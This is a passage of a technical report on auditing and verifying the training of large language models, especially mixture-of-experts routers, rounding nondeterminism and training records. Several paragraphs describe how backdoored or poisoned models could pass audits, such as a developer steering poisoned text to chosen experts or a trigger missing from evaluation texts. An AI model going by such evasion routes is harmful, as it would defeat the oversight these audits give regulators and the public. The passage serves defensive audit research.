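*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation needed to prove training by proving only how well the finished model does on some texts. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. A model with a backdoor could still pass if none of the texts contains its trigger.

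| System | What it checks | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | The log, and a random 1% of steps | 2.02 billion parameters | Up to 1.19 times normal training time |
| Open-1B | Any step, exactly | 1.61 billion | About 5 times normal training time |
| VeriLoRA | Steps of LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 1,000 times normal time per step |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on chosen texts | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations on 512 tokens |

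Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, are more optimistic about the largest models. They want to verify how much computation developers use, because regulators currently rely on developers to report it. The systems in the table are still far from handling the largest models. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model on which VeriLoRA has proved even a fine-tuning step.

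### What a record of an expert would contain

For an MoE model, a useful record would show how each expert started, which tokens it learned from and how its weights changed.

If an expert started from random weights, the record needs to include the seed and the procedure used to generate those weights. If the developer upcycled a dense model, the record needs to include that model's hash and describe any noise added to its weights or any slicing of them. A record like this from Huawei would probably have settled the dispute over Pangu Pro MoE.

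The order of the data isn't enough to show what an expert learned from, because the router sends each expert only some of the tokens. The record therefore also needs the router's decisions, which take up a lot of space. DeepSeek-V3 makes 464 expert selections per token across all its layers. At one byte per selection, a log for its 14.8 trillion training tokens would take up about 6.9 petabytes.

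Saving each expert's updates would be harder still. With the number formats used for Open-1B, each parameter needs two bytes for the weight and eight for running averages that the training algorithm keeps, so a single checkpoint for a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 28 terabytes.

Exactly repeatable training would avoid most of this storage. With only occasional checkpoints, an auditor could use the data and code to recompute the router's decisions and every update. OLMoE's public data and checkpoints come close to such a record, but the checkpoints are 5,000 steps apart, and repeating the training on other hardware would probably not reproduce them exactly.

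The record would also have to cover attention, the shared experts, the router and its balancing biases, and any training after the main run. In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of its own training text, so the developer would have to record that text too.

### When rounding changes which expert learns

Suppose a router has one more expert to choose for a token. Expert 9 scores 1.0001 and expert 12 scores 1.0000, so expert 9 processes the token and is trained on it. An auditor repeats the step on another machine, which adds the numbers in a different order and gives expert 9 a score of 0.9999. Expert 12 now runs and is updated instead of expert 9.

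In a dense model, the same rounding difference would usually change the output only slightly, but here it sends the token through a different set of weights. If expert 9 receives thousands of tokens in a step, losing one hardly affects its update, but if it receives only two, losing one removes half the data for that update. Rarely used experts are the hardest to test in other ways, and their training records could therefore also be the hardest to reproduce.

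Some routers can't represent the difference between these scores. In bf16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so 1.0001 and 1.0000 are both stored as 1. The choice of expert then depends on how the software breaks ties. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) suggests that exact ties may explain some of the routing changes it reports in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

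Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often the choice of experts changes when the same model runs in different software. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in software designed for generating text, then ran the same text through software designed for training. The weights were the same, but about 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens were sent to a different set of experts in at least one layer.

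These figures come from two quite different programs. An auditor who used the developer's own training software would probably see fewer changes, but even a few could make an exact comparison fail.

Ma and colleagues reduced the problem by recording the router's choices in the first program and making the second reuse them. This halved a measure of the difference between the two programs' output probabilities, from 0.0015 to 0.00075. The measure was 0.00064 for a dense Qwen model, which has no router, so the remaining difference was close to what ordinary rounding causes without one.

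An auditor could also replay the recorded choices, but would have to check that they were legitimate. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could send poisoned text to experts of its choosing, as BadSwitch does in training, and the auditor would reproduce the attack without noticing. The auditor could accept a recorded expert only if its score in the replay is within rounding error of the score needed for selection. In the example above, the auditor would accept expert 9 with a score of 0.9999, but not an expert with a score of 0.1.

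Software like RepOps should remove the ambiguity, provided it also fixes how the router breaks ties. Zero-knowledge proofs use exact arithmetic, but the systems Xia and colleagues measured first convert the model's numbers to integers or a fixed number of decimal places. In an MoE model, this conversion could change which experts run, so the proof might describe a slightly different calculation from the one that trained the model.

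No one seems to have tried any of these solutions in a full audit of MoE training. Liu and Sharma say that Witnesses works with any self-contained procedure for updating weights, which should include an MoE's, but they tested only dense models. It is also unclear how much fixed-order arithmetic would slow down a model whose experts are spread over many chips.

### Poisoned data in an honest record

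Even a perfect record shows only that the declared training took place. Donaghy and colleagues say their audit can detect backdoors planted with undisclosed data but doesn't remove biases from the model. The audit also can't show whether the disclosed data is harmless.

Open-1B's dataset contains about 332 million documents from four public collections. Donaghy and colleagues relied mainly on the collections' creators for quality checks. If an outsider had added poisoned documents to one collection, every step that used those documents would still replay exactly, and every hash would match.

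The problem is worse when the data is private. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a hospital trained its FlexOlmo expert on its own records, but outsiders still couldn't search those records for poisoned text.

A training record becomes much more useful once someone has found a trigger. If the data is public, an inspector can search it for the trigger, find the training steps that used the matching documents, and see which experts the router selected for those documents. They can then repeat the steps without the documents and measure how each expert's update changes. This could show how the backdoor entered the model, but not who wrote the documents or whether the developer knew about them.
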